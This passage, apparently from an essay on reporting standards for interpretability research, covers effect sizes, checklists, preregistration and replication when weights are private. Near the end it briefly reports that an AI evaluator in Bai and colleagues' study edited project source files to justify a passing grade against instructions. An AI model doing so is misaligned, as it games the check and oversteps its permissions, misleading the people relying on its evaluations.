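Bai and colleagues' checklist for interpretability research includes an item on effect size, which requires effects to be clearly non-trivial relative to baseline behavior or variability. Of the projects they tested, 6.7% failed this item. The bare "d = 9.1" would pass easily, because the item only screens out effects that are too small. A more helpful item here calls for error bars or a similar measure, with an explanation of what variability they capture, so authors would have to say whether their interval reflects variation across tokens,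 prompts or random seeds.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete list of fields to report. The paper studies autointerpretability scores, which researchers use to compare sparse autoencoder designs. To produce a score, one language model describes what activates a feature, and another tests how well that description predicts the feature's activity. For both models whose features were scored, and on all four metrics tested, choices in the scoring procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder. For one metric in Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts alone accounted for 59% of the variance, while the design accounted for less than 7%.

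Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the four metrics, the ten best features under one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best under another only about as much as expected by chance. van der Ben and colleagues therefore ask authors to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of random draws, the model that writes the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. They also suggest repeating the scoring with new draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. (Here the clusters are features, so a high correlation is good because it means that a feature keeps its score from one draw to the next.) They don't ask authors to report the scoring model or the layer, although they name both as other possible sources of variation, and they don't ask for a null model.

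*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow that starts from the claim instead of the measurement. Researchers should first state which behavior they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they judged the fit. They should then report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained, how uncertain that explanation is, which null models they tested, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

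The workflow also includes checking whether other explanations fit equally well, and the paper gives a small example. Two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with either component alone reproduces the behavior perfectly, so authors who have tested nothing else should report both circuits. Forcing either component to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both components belong in the explanation. This check is a strength of the workflow, but the workflow doesn't mention the unit of analysis or the denominator, so a paper could follow every step and still report a d that nobody can interpret.

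Reblitz-Richardson's checklist focuses on whether an instrument works in a given setting. Most of its items apply to particular situations, such as a model with one dominant dimension, and it doesn't cover how to calculate d. It comes from a single research program and lists only errors that someone caught, so nobody knows how many others it would miss. Reblitz-Richardson found the error about fragility while rereading the published paper, and doesn't claim in the note that the checklist would have prevented it.

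Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that it is too early to fix detailed rules. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and develop guidelines from these discussions. Their example guidelines are deliberately general, such as testing a method on null baselines and reporting negative cases. None of the pitfalls in their main tables concerns how to calculate an effect size. They are probably right that rules for choosing a method would soon be out of date, but rules for describing a calculation are less likely to be, because papers will need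 to state the denominator whatever method produced the scores.

Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard that sets out the minimum a paper must report about experiments measuring the activity of many genes. Brain imaging has similar guidelines, called COBIDAS, from a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. The COBIDAS checklists cover experimental design, scanning, image processing, statistical analysis and data sharing. Much of this would carry over to activation studies, but checklists for language models would also need items for the tokenizer, layer, pooling rule and sampling temperature.

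Conference checklists require less. In 2023, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked authors whether they had reported error bars or other information about statistical significance (quoted in Recht, *standard error of what now*, 2025). An author who reported a d of 9.1 with a narrow confidence interval could truthfully answer yes, even if they had computed d on the same prompts they used to fit the direction.

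Official guidance has focused on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analyzing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misjudge the uncertainty. To address this, NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and also used them to estimate how much of the variation came from different sources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a separate draft for comment until March 2026. That draft includes a stage for analyzing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excludes the interpretation of results. Benchmark results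 are usually percentages, which readers can understand without a standard deviation, so this kind of guidance has little reason to discuss which standard deviation to use as the denominator of d.

People may not follow a published standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published evaluation results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing for 93.9%, and it alone can change a behavioral d severalfold. When a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

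### Preregistration and registered reports

In a preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis, analysis and decision rule before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, psychology adopted both practices after many of its findings failed to replicate. Both practices address choices that readers can't see in a finished paper, such as picking a layer or denominator because it gave the largest d.

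Mahale's study of circuits is an example of preregistration in interpretability. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026, locked the plan before the main run and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also logged every later deviation and whether the decision to deviate came before or after seeing the affected result. The paper lists one preregistered prediction, that the circuits would be indistinguishable from random ones, as rejected. It is dated 12 August, six days after the thresholds were fixed.

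Preregistration is harder to verify in studies of language models than in studies of people. A psychologist usually has no data when registering a plan, but someone with an open model can run the whole experiment in minutes and register the plan afterward. The best safeguard is to register a prediction about data that don't exist yet. In the urgency study, the researchers could publish the direction, the layer, the formula and a prediction that d will exceed 1, and then ask another lab to write the 200 test prompts. They could also make the prediction about a model that hasn't been released yet.

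Such practices are still rare, at least for benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Preregistration shows that researchers didn't choose an analysis for its result, but another defensible analysis might still disagree with it, as most pairs of analyses did in Mahale's grid.

### When the second lab can't use the same model

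A lab can download an open model and repeat the study exactly. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders see only the model's output and can't measure activations at all. The lab with access can still share a good deal, and most of it takes up little space. These sizes are for 200 prompts of 200 tokens each, at two bytes per number:

| What the first lab shares | Size | What another lab can do with it |
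|---|---|---|
| One score per prompt | 0.4 KB | Recalculate d and its interval |
| One score per token | 80 KB | Change the pooling rule and estimate ρ |
| Prompt averages at one layer | 1.6 MB | Refit the direction and shuffle labels |
| Prompt averages at all 32 layers | 52 MB | Repeat the search over layers |
| All activations | 10.5 GB | Repeat everything except running the model |

Reblitz-Richardson deposited the arrays behind the published numbers in a public archive, with a hash for each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so readers can use it to confirm that their copy matches the original.

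A developer that won't release activations could still publish the scores. Outsiders could then check the statistics, but they would have to trust that the scores came from the model. A better arrangement would let them submit their own prompts and receive one score for each. They could then test, for example, whether the urgency direction responds to a neutral passage about newspaper deadlines. This would reveal far less than releasing activations.

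When a company withdraws a model that it offered only through its own service, nobody outside the company can rerun a behavioral experiment on it, and the original answers are the only evidence left. Authors should therefore publish every answer with its date, sampling settings and exact version name. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and only the second identifies a version. Their database also has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. It was empty throughout, but that isn't very informative because the system is new and relies on developers to volunteer the information.

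If the original model is unavailable, the second lab has to use another one, which may divide text into tokens differently. A prompt of 200 tokens in one model might have 180 or 230 in the other. This hardly matters for an average over the whole prompt. With the values from the invented example, d would be 1.72 for 180 tokens and 1.77 for 230. It matters much more for "the last ten tokens", which may cover different words in each model. Authors can avoid this problem by defining positions in terms of the text, such as "from the end of the deadline phrase to the end of the prompt".

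The direction won't transfer to another model, which may have a different number of dimensions. Even if the number is the same, the fortieth dimension of one model has no particular relation to the fortieth of the other. The second lab has to fit a new direction from the same prompts, so it tests the procedure and not the original direction.

Layers are also difficult to match between models. Layer 18 of 32 and layer 27 of 48 are both at 56% of their model's depth, but two models may complete the same step at different relative depths. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3 reacted when harmful content was added to a request and when it was removed. At layer 16, a measure of the asymmetry between the two reactions was 0.82 in Llama and −0.20 in OLMo, which looked like a basic difference between the models. At layer 12, the values were −0.28 and −0.54. The computation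 that determines refusal was apparently complete in Llama before layer 16, so the layer 16 comparison measured the models at different stages of it. Reporting results at every layer for both models would let readers see whether such a difference is only a shift in depth.

### Speed, computing costs and box-ticking

These requirements should apply only to effects that a paper presents as findings. Much of interpretability consists of quick experiments that lead nowhere, and documenting each one fully would waste time and could slow down exploration. Researchers can include an exploratory result without meeting the requirements if they label it as exploratory and say roughly how many things they tried. Negative results have a place too, since NeurIPS (2026) lists them as a separate type of contribution in its reviewer guidelines.

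The amount of computation required is a weaker objection for most studies. The *Dead Salmons* paper points out that 20 draws from a null model are enough for a p-value below 0.05. For the urgency study, running 400 prompts through 20 random networks means processing 1.6 million tokens, which would take minutes on a modern graphics processor.

Twenty draws are the bare minimum, because p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, if a single random network matches the trained one. They still show roughly how large an effect the null model produces, which is often more informative than the p-value. Computation becomes a serious constraint when every draw requires training something large, such as a new sparse autoencoder. In that case, authors can use a null model that needs less compute and say why. Similarly, the instructions in one conference's *paper information checklist* let authors answer "no" if they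 justify it, for example because error bars would take too much computation.

The strongest objection is about box-ticking. Recht thinks the original 2021 NeurIPS question about error bars was reasonable, but complains of "statistics creep" in later versions. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no items force arbitrary decisions when the evidence is mixed. In early runs, their AI evaluator sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

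Answers are easier to check when the questions ask for numbers and files. For example, a reviewer can check the answer to "What did you divide by?" more easily than a yes to "Did you report an effect size?" Checking also has to be quick, because the human experts in Bai and colleagues' study needed an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate one project. With a file of scores and a stated formula, a reviewer could recalculate d in a few minutes. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the prompts were well chosen and whether the null model was a fair comparison.
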